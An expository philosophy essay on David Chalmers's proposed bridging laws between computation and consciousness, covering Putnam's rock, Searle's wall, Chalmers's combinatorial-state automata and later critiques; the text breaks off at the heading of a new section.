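# Chalmers's bridging laws: can a rule linking computation to consciousness avoid being arbitrary, and which simulations would it count?

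## What a bridging law is and where arbitrary choices could enter

A bridging law, or psychophysical law, is a proposed law of nature that connects physical systems with conscious experience. Given a full physical description of a brain, a bat or a computer, we could use such a law to work out whether it has experiences and, if so, what they are like. Nobody has a complete one yet. The philosopher David Chalmers has argued since the 1990s that there must be such laws. He also thinks the physical feature that matters is a system's pattern of cause and effect, which a computation can specify. If he is right, a computer running the right program would be conscious, and so would a good enough emulation of a human brain.

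Critics object that a law linking computation to consciousness is arbitrary. A physical system doesn't itself specify which program it runs, so someone has to decide how to identify the program, and then which programs go with experience. How serious this objection is depends on what "arbitrary" means and which part of the law the critic is objecting to.

### Why physics might need a supplement

Here, a system is conscious if there is something it is like to be that system, a phrase that Chalmers (1996), in *The Conscious Mind*, takes from Thomas Nagel. For example, there is something it is like to taste peppermint or to hear middle C on a piano. Philosophers call this phenomenal consciousness. It differs from being awake, attentive or self-aware, which "conscious" can also mean in ordinary speech, and from intelligence, which concerns what a system can do. In a 2019 interview, 80,000 Hours'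 *David Chalmers on the nature and ethics of consciousness*, Chalmers allows that a system might be quite intelligent and have no experience at all, or have experience without being very intelligent.

Chalmers's argument that a complete physics would not already cover experience rests on a distinction between two ways in which one set of facts can depend on another. The first is logical dependence. If some of the particles in our world make up a living kangaroo, then any world with exactly the same physical facts also contains a living kangaroo, and it would be contradictory to say that the kangaroo there is not alive. The second is natural dependence, which holds only because of a law of nature. For one mole of an ideal gas, pressure *p*, volume *V* and temperature *T* obey *pV* = *KT*, where *K* is a constant, so volume and temperature determine the pressure everywhere in our world. But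 a world with a larger *K* involves no contradiction. Chalmers illustrates the difference with an image from Saul Kripke, in which God needs to do nothing more to make kangaroos after making the physical facts, but must add a law where the dependence is merely natural.

Chalmers argues that the physical facts do not entail the facts about experience. He finds no contradiction in the idea of a zombie, a being physically identical to a person but with no experience, or of a physical twin of himself who has a blue experience wherever he has a red one. He also uses Frank Jackson's story of Mary, a neuroscientist who knows every physical fact about colour vision but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. When she first sees red she learns something, so the physical facts did not include it. In his 1995 paper *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness*, he gives a general reason, which is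 that from facts about structure and dynamics one can derive only more facts about structure and dynamics. Such facts can explain how a brain discriminates colours and reports on them, but not why any of this comes with experience.

Many philosophers disagree. A common reply is that people can imagine water not being H₂O, even though it could not have been anything else, so zombies may also be imaginable but impossible. Chalmers answers that people who imagine this are misdescribing a possible world that contains some other watery liquid. Zombie worlds would likewise still be possible if we renamed what they lack. Illusionists go further and hold that the special experiences people believe they have are an illusion produced by the brain's model of itself. Chalmers himself is uncertain. He told 80,000 Hours that he gave about 30% credence to dualism, on which experience and the physical are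 both fundamental, 30% to panpsychism, on which consciousness is present at the base of the physical world, and 10% to illusionism.

The charge of arbitrariness can trouble a materialist as much as a dualist. A materialist who accepts that nobody can deduce experience from physics still needs principles that specify which physical processes go with which experiences. *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness* argues that such a materialist must take those principles as basic in any explanation. Only someone who denies that there are experiences to explain avoids the charge entirely.

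The laws Chalmers has in mind would leave physics as it is, including how particles move. They would be added to the list of basic laws, as Maxwell's laws of electromagnetism were in the nineteenth century, when physicists found that mechanical principles could not explain electrical phenomena.

### Functionalism, simulation and upload

Functionalism is the view that mental states are defined by what causes them, what they cause, and how they interact with other states. Computational functionalism describes these causal roles in terms of computation. Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, define it as the view that computational organization determines consciousness, and add that nobody has specified exactly what "computational organization" covers.

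Some functionalists identify consciousness with the functions that mental states perform. Chalmers thinks they are explaining something else, because one could explain everything a state does without explaining how it feels. But he accepts a functionalist law of nature, under which a system with the right organization has experience. Campero and colleagues likewise point out that even if dualism is true, a psychophysical law could make the right computation sufficient for consciousness. Under Chalmers's version of the law, which he calls the principle of organizational invariance, any two systems with the same fine-grained organization have the same experiences.

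A law of this kind implies substrate independence, the claim that a mind does not depend on the material that carries it. Percy (2024), in *Are algorithms always arbitrary?*, uses the term "substrate neutrality" and adds the necessary condition that the material can carry the required causal structure. Transistors can carry that structure for many computations, and so can water running through suitable channels.

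A simulation here is a computer process that takes a model of a system through its successive states. In a neuron-by-neuron simulation of a brain, each neuron has its own memory location. Chalmers stresses that these locations are physical, voltages in circuits, and that they affect one another in the same pattern as the neurons do. An upload is a simulation of a particular person's brain, meant to continue or copy that person's mind. One imagined way to create an upload is to replace the neurons one at a time with silicon chips that do the same work. Chalmers separates the question of whether the upload would be conscious from the question of whether it would be the same person. A bridging law directly addresses the first question.

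### The two steps of a computational law

A program is an abstract object, like a number, while a brain is a physical object. Connecting them requires an account of implementation, the relation between a computation and a physical system that runs it. The easiest case is the finite-state automaton (FSA), an abstract machine with a finite list of states, none of which has internal parts, and rules for moving between them.

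Suppose an automaton has two states, A and B, and always goes from A to B and from B to A. Suppose also that a clock pendulum takes two seconds to swing there and back, and that we look at it once a second, writing down A if the bob is left of centre and B if it is right of centre. A second after each look, the bob is at the mirror-image point on the other side. Unless every look catches it at dead centre, A is therefore always followed by B and B by A, so the pendulum runs the automaton.

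Most automata also take inputs and produce outputs. A lamp with a push-button has two internal states, and one can write its four rules as pairs:

- (off, push) → (on, light)
- (off, no push) → (off, dark)
- (on, push) → (off, dark)
- (on, no push) → (on, light)

*A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition* (Chalmers 2012, written in 1993) gives the general condition. A physical system implements an automaton if there is a mapping *f* from the system's physical states, inputs and outputs to the automaton's formal ones that passes a test for every rule (S, I) → (S′, O′). Whenever the system is in a physical state that *f* maps to S and receives an input that *f* maps to I, this must reliably cause it to enter a state that *f* maps to S′ and produce an output that *f* maps to O′. For the lamp, *f* maps a vast number of arrangements of atoms to the single state "on". Because the test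 covers every rule, it must be true that a push would switch the lamp on, even when nobody pushes it.

A computational bridging law then has two steps:

1. From physical system to computation: system P implements computation M.
2. From computation to experience: whatever implements M has experience E.

The first step needs a definition of implementation and physical facts about P. The second step is the law of nature itself, and it is a strong claim. Chalmers points out that a stomach also implements some computation, but a workstation running the same computation would digest nothing. He claims that minds are different, in that any system running a computation from a certain class has a mind. He argues this for cognition in general in the 1993 text, and for conscious experience in particular in *The Conscious Mind*.

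### Three choices

Anyone who writes down a law of this form has to make three choices, and each has drawn the charge of arbitrariness.

We choose the mapping at the first step. For the pendulum, we could have written A for "moving left" and B for "moving right" and got the same automaton under a different mapping. We could also have written A for everything, which gives the one-state automaton that every object runs. This freedom to choose matters little for a pendulum, but Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that it is great enough for a rock to run any finite-state automaton.

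Someone also has to choose where the system ends. Percy imagines a blind user who types a maths question into a laptop. The laptop shows the question on its screen, and a robot reads the screen, works out the answer and speaks it aloud. For this user the algorithm runs through the laptop and robot together, but for someone watching the screen it might end at the laptop. Percy lists three choices: the system's boundary, its inputs and outputs, and the meaning of their states. All three belong to this first step.

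The grain is the level of detail at which one divides a system into parts and states. If we observe the pendulum every half second instead of every second, and split each side of the swing into an outward and a returning half, it runs a cycle of four states. The two-state description is still true. A brain can be described by region, by neuron or by molecule, and two systems can match at one of these levels and differ at the next. Campero and colleagues mention bubble sort and merge sort, two procedures that put a list in order. They turn the same inputs into the same outputs by different steps, so a law would distinguish them only if it took the steps into account. For his example of a brain, Chalmers gives each neuron its own place in the formal description and adds other components if they turn out to be relevant, but someone still has to specify what makes a component relevant.

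The second step is to specify the class of conscious computations. Even if everyone agreed on what every object in the world computes, we would still need to specify which of those computations bring experience with them, and of what sort. The law therefore needs either a list of the qualifying computations or a criterion for membership. It also has to handle objects that run several computations at once. Chalmers observes that the machine on his desk was running a text editor, a clock program and various parts of both at the same time, and that no single mapping is the official one.

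### Two complaints under one word

"Arbitrary" can mean unexplained. Chalmers concedes that "the ultimate laws of nature will always at some point seem arbitrary" in this sense. Physics doesn't explain why there is matter in the first place, and people don't reject theories of matter for that reason. If the second step of a bridging law is also a brute fact, that alone is not a reason to reject the law.

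Not every brute law is acceptable, though. Chalmers notes that the evidence each person has from their own case is compatible with the theory that people are conscious only in odd-numbered years. It is also compatible with solipsism, on which only one person is conscious, and he dismisses solipsism partly for its "great arbitrariness". To rule out such theories, he prefers the simplest laws that fit the evidence. So a critic may still object that a bridging law is pieced together arbitrarily, even if they cannot object that it is unexplained.

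In the other sense, which Percy uses, a choice is arbitrary if no option is privileged without bringing in an external observer. For example, the stars of Orion are where they are, but people decided to group them into a constellation. Such dependence on an observer is harmless for a laptop, because the user can supply the interpretation. For consciousness, Percy argues, it leads to a regress, because the observer's point of view is what the theory was supposed to explain. It would also mean that one person could change whether another is conscious by looking at them differently. *Counterfactual computational vehicles of consciousness*, a 2006 conference talk, recounts Mark Bishop's related argument that if computation involves little or no causation, what a system computes is too observer-relative to support any explanation by law.

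The mapping is most open to the objection that it depends on the observer, and the class of conscious computations to the objection that it is unexplained. Grain is open to both objections. Chalmers accepts that the mapping is slightly relative to the observer, since a person's interests determine which of a machine's many computations they attend to. But he denies that those interests affect whether the machine is running a given computation.

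A defender can write the choice into the law so that no observer makes it, but the law is then open to the complaint that it is arbitrary. Chalmers does some of this when he suggests that, for automata whose states have several components, each component should correspond to a separate region of the physical system. One can then ask why regions should matter, and every further clause about mappings, grain or class makes the law less simple. Chalmers expects the fundamental laws of consciousness to be short enough to print on the front of a T-shirt. But he offers organizational invariance as a high-level regularity, like thermodynamics before statistical mechanics, and such a regularity can be complicated if a simpler law explains it. The choices would then have to follow from that simpler law, which nobody has yet found.

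## Does every object run every computation? Putnam, Searle and Chalmers's reply, 1988–1996

A pendulum runs the two-state automaton because of the way it moves. In 1988 the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that a rock lying on the ground for a few minutes runs that automaton too, along with every other finite-state automaton that has no inputs. If he is right, the first step of a computational bridging law, which identifies the computations a physical system implements, gives much the same answer for every object.

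Putnam contributed a proof, but the worry is older. Shagrir (2022), in *The Nature of Physical Computation*, traces an early version to Ian Hinckfuss in the 1970s. Hinckfuss pointed out that a bucket of water standing in the sun has the functional organization of a human being if we group its states suitably.

### A rock from 12:00 to 12:07

Putnam gave the proof in an appendix to his book *Representation and Reality*, and Chalmers (1996) goes through it in detail in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*. It starts from an object's maximal state, Putnam's term for its complete physical condition at an instant. Putnam assumes that an ordinary object is never in the same maximal state twice, because it is always exposed to light and gravity from natural clocks elsewhere. Chalmers suspects that signals from several sources could cancel out and let an object repeat a state. But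 he accepts the assumption, since a theorem about every object that never repeats a state would still be strong.

We can divide the time from 12:00 to 12:07 into seven one-minute intervals. Let *s*₁ be the set of all maximal states the rock passes through from 12:00 until just before 12:01, *s*₂ the set for the next minute, and so on up to *s*₇. No maximal state occurs twice, so no two of these sets overlap.

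The automaton alternates between A and B, so over seven steps it goes ABABABA. Putnam defines two physical states to match:

- *a* = *s*₁ or *s*₃ or *s*₅ or *s*₇
- *b* = *s*₂ or *s*₄ or *s*₆

If we map *a* to A and *b* to B, the rock goes through ABABABA between 12:00 and 12:07, just as the automaton does.

The same recipe works for any automaton without inputs. If the automaton goes from A to B to C and then stays in C, we map *s*₁ to A, *s*₂ to B and the other five sets to C. *Three Challenges to Chalmers on Computational Implementation* (Sprevak 2012) describes the rock as tracing a path through the space of its possible physical conditions. The path has no loops, so Putnam can cut it into segments and label them however he likes.

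Chalmers thinks some readers have misread Putnam's proof when they complain that the nature of state *a* changes from minute to minute. Putnam uses clock times to pick out the states, but each state is a fixed set of physical conditions, whatever the time.

Putnam also needs *a* to cause *b*, because a mere sequence would be a coincidence. He imagines a being with unlimited mathematical ability who knows that the rock is in *a* at a certain moment and what is acting on it from outside. This being could work out the rock's maximal state. It could then use the laws of nature and all later outside influences to work out everything the rock does up to 12:07, including its change to *b*.

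### Automata with inputs and outputs

Putnam does not claim that a rock runs automata with inputs and outputs. He lets us group internal states as we please, but not everything can count as an input or an output, and most rocks do not respond to inputs in the right way. His second result is that anything with an automaton's outward behaviour runs that automaton, whatever happens inside it.

To show how much this would include, Chalmers describes two automata that output zero whatever the input. One does nothing else, while the other takes a number and exhaustively checks whether it is prime, outputting zero at every step and again at the end, whatever the answer. We would expect most devices that run the simple automaton not to run the complicated one, but Putnam's second result implies that they run both.

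Putnam concluded that functionalism implies behaviourism, the view that having a mind is just being disposed to behave in certain ways. Functionalists thought they had improved on behaviourism by also requiring the right internal organization. But if everything with the right behaviour has the right organization, this requirement adds nothing.

Shagrir points out that this depends on how we identify inputs and outputs. If anything that plays the right role can be an input, we can treat inputs like further internal states, and then nearly every object runs these automata too. If inputs and outputs must be of a particular physical or biological kind, rocks are excluded only by their behaviour.

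### Searle's wall

Searle (1990) reached a similar conclusion with a much less technical argument in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, an address to the American Philosophical Association. He said that the wall behind him was running WordStar, a word processor of the period, because some pattern in the movements of the wall's molecules had the same formal structure as the program. He added that a big enough wall would run any program, including any program that the brain runs.

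Searle did not prove this. A typical wall contains more than 10²⁵ atoms, as Sprevak notes, so there is a lot of activity to search for the pattern, but one could reasonably ask Searle to produce it. Shagrir reports that the philosopher Jack Copeland gave a proof in 1996. Copeland considered a machine with registers, which are slots for storing values. He showed that we can always label the parts of a large enough object so that the registers do what the program requires, provided that a register can be in different parts of the object at different times. He took this as a reason to criticize Searle's notion of implementation.

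Searle does not rely much on the wall example. He thinks a tighter definition of computation, perhaps one that mentions causal relations among a program's states, could probably exclude the wall. His main objection is that computation is not a physical feature of anything. People say you can make a computer out of pigeons, but nobody says this of a carburettor. According to Searle, a carburettor is defined by the physical effects it produces, whereas anything counts as a computer if an observer can assign 0s and 1s to its states.

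### What this would do to a bridging law

Suppose it is a law of nature that whatever implements a certain automaton experiences the taste of peppermint. If the automaton has no inputs, then by Putnam's theorem the rock tastes peppermint between 12:00 and 12:07. If a similar law holds for hearing middle C, the rock hears middle C at the same time. The theorem also covers brains, so every brain would have both experiences, and these laws would not help explain why a person has one experience and not another.

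Shagrir sets out the argument as a simple refutation of the computational theory of mind. If every object implements every automaton, and some automaton suffices for a mind, then chairs and hurricanes have minds, which they do not. Putnam responded by giving up the theory. One could instead accept that rocks have minds like ours, but this is a much stronger claim than the panpsychism to which Chalmers gives some credence.

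Putnam's result about automata with inputs and outputs is less drastic. A law stated in terms of these automata would not apply to rocks, but it would in effect link behaviour to experience. Two systems that always respond in the same way would have the same experiences, even if one reasons and the other only looks up its answers.

If Searle's objection is right, the law has no physical fact to start from. Sprevak uses "realism about computation" for the view that we can explain implementation without mentioning anyone's beliefs, interests or attitudes. A law that derives experience from computation needs this realism to avoid the regress that Percy describes.

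### Rules for what did not happen

Chalmers lets Putnam group the rock's physical conditions into states however he likes, which makes Putnam's argument harder to answer. He could have made the natural objection that *a* is not a proper physical state, since the conditions it groups together have nothing in common except that the rock was in them during certain minutes. But he doubts that there is an objective distinction between natural and unnatural states that could support this objection, and he thinks the distinction would have to be objective if having a mind is an objective matter.

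Chalmers argues that Putnam reads the automaton's rules too weakly. The rock obeys the rule "A is followed by B" only in the sense that, each time it was in *a* during those seven minutes, *b* came next. But implementation requires that if the system were in *a*, however it got there, it would go into *b*. Chalmers calls this a strong conditional. A pendulum satisfies one because if we let go of the bob anywhere to the left of centre, it will be on the right a second later.

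The rock does not satisfy this requirement. If a lorry had driven past at 12:01, the vibrations would have shaken the rock into maximal states that it never actually reached and that belong to neither *a* nor *b*. Putnam imagines a calculator who avoids this problem only by knowing in advance everything that will act on the rock. Chalmers objects that this knowledge is illegitimate, since of course we can say what state the rock will be in if we fix every influence on it for the next minute.

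Most automata also have rules that a given run never uses. Suppose an automaton has the rules for A and B, plus two more that take C to D and D to C. If it starts in A, it will never reach C, and Putnam's mapping doesn't assign any physical state to C. We could pick one at random, but we'd have no reason to expect it to lead to a state that maps to D. The strong conditional must hold for every rule, including those the run never uses, so the mapping has to cover all of the automaton's states. Putnam's mapping matches only a trace, a record of one run, and many different automata can produce the same trace.

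Putnam had considered a different objection about counterfactuals, that *a* causes *b* only if the rock would not have gone into *b* without having been in *a*. On David Lewis's theory, we test such a statement by looking at the possible worlds most similar to ours, and Putnam thought this notion of similarity too vague to use. Chalmers doesn't need it, because he asks only that *b* follow in all, or perhaps most, of the situations in which the system is in *a*, whether or not they resemble the actual one. He compares this with gravity, which would not be a law if it held only between 12:00 and 12:07 today because of unusual conditions. He doesn't settle whether to make an exception for extraordinary circumstances, so his definition leaves some choice about how reliable a system has to be.

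### A clock and a dial

Chalmers then shows how to close most of the gap he found in Putnam's proof. He supposes that the object contains a clock, a part that goes through a fixed series of states whatever happens around it. Patterns of radioactive decay might serve as the clock. He also supposes that the object contains a dial, a part that has many possible states and stays in whichever one we put it in. Marks on a rock would serve as the dial.

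Write [*i*, *j*] for the state in which the clock is at *i* and the dial is at *j*. The automaton with four states, which alternates between A and B or between C and D, then gets this mapping:

- [1, 1], [3, 1], [5, 1] and so on → A
- [2, 1], [4, 1], [6, 1] and so on → B
- [1, 2], [3, 2], [5, 2] and so on → C
- [2, 2], [4, 2], [6, 2] and so on → D

If the dial is at 1, the object alternates between A and B, and if the dial had been at 2, it would have alternated between C and D. The clock is reliable, so these transitions would still occur if a lorry drove past. Every state of the automaton also has a corresponding physical state, so the object passes the stricter test. An automaton with more separate sequences just needs a dial with more positions. If the clock ran out, its last state would have no successor, so Chalmers supposes that it has infinitely many states. He does not think this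 especially unrealistic, since many physical systems vary continuously.

So every object with a clock and a dial implements every inputless finite-state automaton, and Putnam's conclusion almost entirely holds. Chalmers replies that such automata cannot describe a mind. Each state has exactly one successor, so every sequence of states eventually loops. A wind-up toy could go through such a sequence, and perhaps so could a videotape of someone's life. Chalmers thinks a mind must be capable of more than one sequence of states, though he notes that Tim Maudlin doubts unused possibilities can matter to experience.

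A person who is blind, deaf and completely paralysed seems to be a counterexample, since this person may well have a mind but has no inputs. Chalmers answers that we can count stimulation of the optic nerve or the visual cortex as an input, and that the person's state would still change if such stimulation occurred. This answer is plausible, but it depends on where we draw the system's boundary.

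### An input memory and a dial

An automaton with inputs can branch, and Putnam's construction fails again for lack of strong conditionals. It matches the states of the rock, or of some better-behaved system, to the automaton's response to the inputs that actually came, and doesn't guarantee a match for any others. Adding a clock and a dial doesn't help, because they go through the same states whatever the inputs are. We can't always fix the mapping afterwards either, because two different histories may lead to the same physical state even though they would put the automaton in two different states.

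Chalmers again finds a repair, which is to give the system an input memory, a part that goes into a different state for every possible series of inputs. The push-button lamp's automaton is on after an odd number of pushes and off after an even number. A device could give light and darkness at the right times and also record each input, push or no push, on a paper tape. We can map every tape with an odd number of pushes to "on" and every tape with an even number to "off". Another push always switches the tape between odd and even, and no push leaves it as it was. All four of the lamp's rules are therefore true of the device, including for inputs it never receives, even if the tape has nothing to do with the light.

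Any system with an input memory and a dial implements every automaton that behaves the same way. The dial covers states that the automaton would not reach from its starting point. So the machine that always outputs zero, once we add a tape and a dial, implements the automaton that tests for primes. Chalmers calls this counterintuitive but says that we seem to be stuck with it. If minds depended on such automata, any two people who behaved alike would be mentally alike as long as each carried a video camera and a dial.

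Lookup tables create the same difficulty. A giant lookup table, an idea from the philosopher Ned Block, is a tree with an output stored for each series of inputs. The table's place in the tree records its past inputs, so it may implement every automaton that behaves as it does. Chalmers says "may" because any tree in our world is finite, and the rules fail at its outer edge, where there is nothing left to look up. But human lives are finite too. With ten possible inputs at each step, a tree for 100 steps would need more than 10¹⁰⁰ entries, so we won't encounter one in practice. Chalmers still finds it troubling that even an infinite table should be as conscious as a person.

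He adds an argument that Putnam doesn't give, which needs no tapes or dials. If a system implements two automata, each sufficient for its behaviour, and the more complicated one implements the simpler one, it is natural to attribute the system's mental properties to the simpler one and treat the rest as detail. But by a standard theorem, any two finite-state automata with the same behaviour implement a common, simpler automaton that also has this behaviour. So two systems that behave alike would get their mental properties from the same automaton. To avoid this behaviourism, one must either drop the principle about simpler automata or stop using finite-state automata as the basis for minds.

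One could try to exclude the tape because it doesn't affect what the device does. Chalmers is unsure that this would work, because the calculation in the prime-testing machine doesn't affect its output either. He leaves the possibility open and changes the formalism.

### Automata with parts

Because the states of a finite-state automaton have no internal structure, Putnam could match them with arbitrary groups of physical states. Chalmers instead uses a combinatorial-state automaton, or CSA, in which each state is a list [*S*¹, *S*², …, *S*ⁿ]. Each entry has a finite number of possible values and its own rule for determining its next value from the current list and inputs. Often the rule depends on only a few neighbouring entries. Outputs have their own rules of the same kind.

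A physical system implements a CSA under these conditions:

1. We can divide the system into parts, one for each entry, with each part in a separate physical region.
2. There is a mapping from the states of each part to the values of the corresponding entry, and similar mappings for inputs and outputs.
3. For every possible combination of values and inputs, being in a physical state that maps to that combination reliably causes the system to go into a state, and produce an output, that map to the ones the rules give.

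A small example shows how much stricter this is. The automaton has two entries, X and Y, each either 0 or 1. At each step, X takes Y's old value, and Y becomes 1 if the old values differed and 0 if they matched. The automaton goes from [0, 1] to [1, 1], then to [1, 0], then back to [0, 1]. If it starts at [0, 0], it stays there.

If we ignore the parts, this is an automaton with four states, three in a loop and one by itself. An object with a clock and a dial runs this automaton, but it doesn't run the CSA. If the clock is X and the dial is Y, then Y never changes, though it should. If we use two clocks instead, one for X and one for Y, neither affects the other. To implement the CSA, the object needs two parts that interact, so that changing Y alone would change what X does next.

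The conditions multiply quickly as we add parts. In *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, Chalmers considers a CSA with 1,000 entries, each with ten possible values. There are 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible lists, and each needs a rule that picks its successor from those same 10¹⁰⁰⁰ lists. The chance that an arbitrary set of physical states would satisfy all of these rules is less than one in (10¹⁰⁰⁰)^(10¹⁰⁰⁰), a number with about 10¹⁰⁰³ zeros. Requiring the transitions to be reliable would lower the chance further.

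This figure gives the odds for a mapping chosen blindly, whereas Putnam chooses his after seeing what the rock does. But hindsight helps him less here than it did before, because whatever values he assigns to the states of one part have to give the right results in combination with every value of the other 999. Chalmers grants that he has no proof, because as long as we don't know what matter is ultimately made of, we cannot rule out that every proton has an infinitely rich internal structure in which all computations are going on. But someone who believes this would need a remarkably strong argument.

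CSAs with finitely many parts can compute only what finite-state automata can. Chalmers prefers them because fewer physical systems implement them, and because other kinds of computation translate into them easily. In the CSA for a Turing machine, the idealized computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, one entry gives the state of the head. Each of the others gives the symbol on one square of the tape and whether the head is there. He admits that some translations involve arbitrary decisions, such as whether writing a symbol and moving the head is one transition or two, but he thinks they matter little. That may be right for explaining what a computer is doing, but it is less clearly right for a law of consciousness, because the two translations describe different CSAs and the law has to be stated in terms of one or the other.

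CSAs also give Chalmers another way to handle the paralysed person. A CSA can have a complicated structure without any inputs, because its parts act on one another. The person's mind could then depend on what would happen if some neurons were in different states, and we wouldn't have to find inputs inside the skull.

The wall almost certainly fails the test. Even if some pattern among its molecules matches one run of WordStar, we have no reason to think the molecules would have followed the program if the run had gone differently. This would not satisfy Searle, who had already allowed that a better definition could exclude the wall. But he says computation depends on an observer because somebody has to assign the 0s and 1s, and Chalmers's definition doesn't require anyone to do so. A mapping under which the parts would interact in the required way either exists or doesn't, whether or not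 anyone has found it. Searle may answer that this relation is not what we mean by "computation". Shagrir, who thinks Chalmers's account largely avoids the triviality results, agrees that computing requires something more, because stomachs and hurricanes also implement automata but do not compute. However, a bridging law could refer to the relation by another name.

### What Chalmers left open

Chalmers points out two defects in his own definition. One is that it still admits some false implementations, although these would be too large to exist.

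To build one, we need to give each part more than a memory of its own inputs. If three parts in states *a*, *b* and *c* each added an input *I* to their own record, their new states would be *aI*, *bI* and *cI*. Each part would change in the same way whatever the others were doing, while the CSA's rules will usually make its next state depend on them. If every part instead records the state of all the parts, each goes into the state *abcI*, which contains the complete previous state of the system. For any combination of parts, however we shuffle them, we can then work out what the CSA's rules would give next and map the new states accordingly. The system therefore passes the test even though it only keeps records.

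But with *n* parts, the records get about *n* times as long at every step. With three parts, they are about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times their original length after 100 steps. For the CSA with 1,000 parts, the system would grow by a factor of 10³⁰ in ten steps. Chalmers argues that any implementation that works in Putnam's way must grow like this, because each part has to be sensitive to every previous value of every other part. If the CSA were complicated enough for a mind, the system would reach the limits of the universe before it had simulated even a second of the brain's activity.

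Chalmers notes that if the link between computation and mind is only a law of nature, as in his bridging law, then systems that nature does not permit don't threaten it. He still thinks the definition should exclude these systems, because they seem to lack the right causal structure. He suggests a "uniformity" clause, which would require a single causal mechanism behind each transition of the CSA rather than several different ones. He also mentions a clause about causal relevance, but he doesn't say how to spell out either suggestion. The uniformity clause looks like the complaint about unnatural states that he declined to make against Putnam. Applying it would require an objective way to tell when two physical processes count as the same mechanism, and he had doubted that natural and unnatural states could be objectively distinguished.

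His other worry is that the definition excludes too much. He calls the requirement that each part have its own region "somewhat arbitrary", and ordinary computers with virtual memory break it because they move stored values around. But he cannot drop it, because without it anything that implements the undivided automaton also implements the CSA, and CSAs are no improvement. For example, the object with a clock and a dial can run the four-state version of my two-entry example. We can then define X as 1 whenever the object's state maps to [1, 1] or [1, 0], and Y as 1 whenever its state maps to [0, 1] or [1, 1]. X and Y defined this way follow their rules, so the object would implement the CSA too.

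Chalmers needs the parts to be independent of one another in some strong sense, and separate regions are the easiest way to ensure that. Separate regions also rule out Copeland's version of the wall, in which registers move from one part of the object to another. But values in virtual memory move too. Chalmers suggests two ways to handle this. One is to find a looser condition that still keeps the parts independent. The other is to say that the computer implements a more complicated CSA with fixed regions, which is related to the original CSA by pure mathematics, through the pointers that track each value's location. He leaves open how far one can loosen the conditions before the wrong systems qualify.

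### Brown and the other commentators

Curtis Brown (2004), in *Implementation and indeterminacy*, asks whether Chalmers means the CSA to be a model of computation in its own right or only a convenient form for translating other models into. Brown argues that it isn't a model of computation in the usual sense, because it doesn't represent algorithms clearly, is too loosely related to physical implementations, and is too powerful, since a CSA can carry out any computation in a single step.

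An entry's rule can be any function of the whole list. If some of the entries hold the digits of a number, we can give another entry the rule "become 1 if the number is prime, and 0 otherwise". The CSA then tests for primes in one transition, and its description doesn't specify how. If the list is infinite, the rule could even be a function that no computer can calculate, which is why Brown also says that CSAs can "compute" the uncomputable unless Chalmers restricts them. Chalmers had said that the infinite case needs restrictions to keep lists and rules from containing infinite information, but he had not worked them out.

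Finite CSAs avoid the problem about the uncomputable, and Chalmers thinks they are enough for any practical purpose. The single step is more of a problem for a bridging law, because two devices could implement the same one-step CSA while testing for primes by quite different methods. This raises the same question about the choice of grain as bubble sort and merge sort did.

Brown (2012), in *Combinatorial-state automata and models of computation*, suggests that finite CSAs without inputs have trivial implementations very similar to the ones Chalmers introduced CSAs to avoid. If so, Chalmers can no longer use his second answer about the paralysed person, which relied on a CSA without inputs, and has to go back to finding inputs inside the skull. A simulated brain that runs with no connection to the outside world would raise the same problem.

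Frances Egan (2012), in *Metaphysics and Computational Cognitive Science*, assumes for the sake of argument that Chalmers's conditions exclude the rock and the wall. She objects that cognitive scientists seldom describe anything as a CSA. For example, they explain how desert ants find their way home by saying that the ant computes the distance and direction to its nest, a mathematical function with little or no internal structure. She proposes identifying the right level of detail by how a mechanism is used. Even if a rock happened to contain microscopic states that mirrored addition, nobody could use it to add, because nobody could tell those states apart. Inside a brain, the users are other neural processes, which respond only to fairly large changes. A bridging law could adopt this suggestion without bringing in a conscious observer, but then whether a mechanism had experiences would depend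 partly on what the processes around it could detect.

Commentators disagree about whether Chalmers has answered Putnam and Searle. Shagrir thinks he has, perhaps with some modifications. Sprevak argues that Chalmers's account fails to block the triviality arguments, is not general enough, and leaves important relations unclear.

The *Journal of Cognitive Science* published twelve commentaries on the 1993 text, along with a reply from Chalmers in 2012. He still agreed with the text in broad outline, if not in every detail. Shagrir cites the reply as a call for pluralism about computation, the view that there is more than one legitimate notion of it. Shagrir also thinks Chalmers would accept formalisms from outside the mathematical theory of computation, as long as they describe how a system changes over time. This weakens Brown's complaint that the CSA is not a proper model of computation,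 because a bridging law requires a description of causal organization but not a theory of algorithms. It does not help with the trivial implementations. It also does not show that causal organization gives rise to minds, which Chalmers had described in 1996 as the harder half of the story.

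## Chalmers's proposed law: same organization, same experience, 1995–1996

Even with a sound definition of implementation, the claim that the right causal organization brings experience with it needs its own argument. Chalmers (1995) argued for it in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* with two thought experiments about replacing neurons with silicon chips. Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as the redness of red. A year later, he set out the argument at length in *The Conscious Mind*, along with two other laws and a guess at what might underlie all three.

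### Consciousness and awareness

Chalmers starts from the regularities that each of us can find in our own case. To extend them to other people, he assumes that people's reports about their experiences are mostly accurate. He can't prove this, but he thinks that if it were entirely false, we could not develop a theory of consciousness. Much of what follows depends on this assumption.

His first regularity links experience to what he calls awareness. A system is aware of information, in his sense, when that information is directly available to guide a wide range of its behaviour. If you see a red book on the table, you can point to it, describe it or reach around it. If you know your bicycle is downstairs but are thinking about something else, you have to call that fact to mind before you can use it, and until then you don't experience the bicycle. People with blindsight, which results from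 damage to the visual cortex, say they see nothing in part of their visual field. Yet when they have to guess whether a light there is red or green, they are right far more often than wrong. They apparently don't experience the light, but they also lack the usual direct access to the information, so the case fits the regularity.

Chalmers proposes, as a law of nature, that consciousness and awareness go together in every system. A more detailed law, structural coherence, is that their structures mirror each other. For example, the colours we experience vary along three dimensions (red to green, yellow to blue, black to white), and the visual system also encodes colour along three dimensions. A biologist who knew every distinction a bat can make and use could infer from this law a good deal about how the bat's experiences resemble and differ from one another, but still wouldn't know what any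 of them is like.

Chalmers doesn't think these high-level laws could be basic, because "awareness" is too vague. The word clearly applies to a dog and debatably to a fly, but it has no definite meaning for much simpler systems. A basic law would have to be exact and link simple physical features to simple properties of experience. Together with the physical facts, the basic laws would have to determine every fact about experience, and the high-level laws would have to follow from them. For now, the high-level laws can be used to test proposed basic laws, since one that conflicts with them is probably wrong.

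### What survives a change of material

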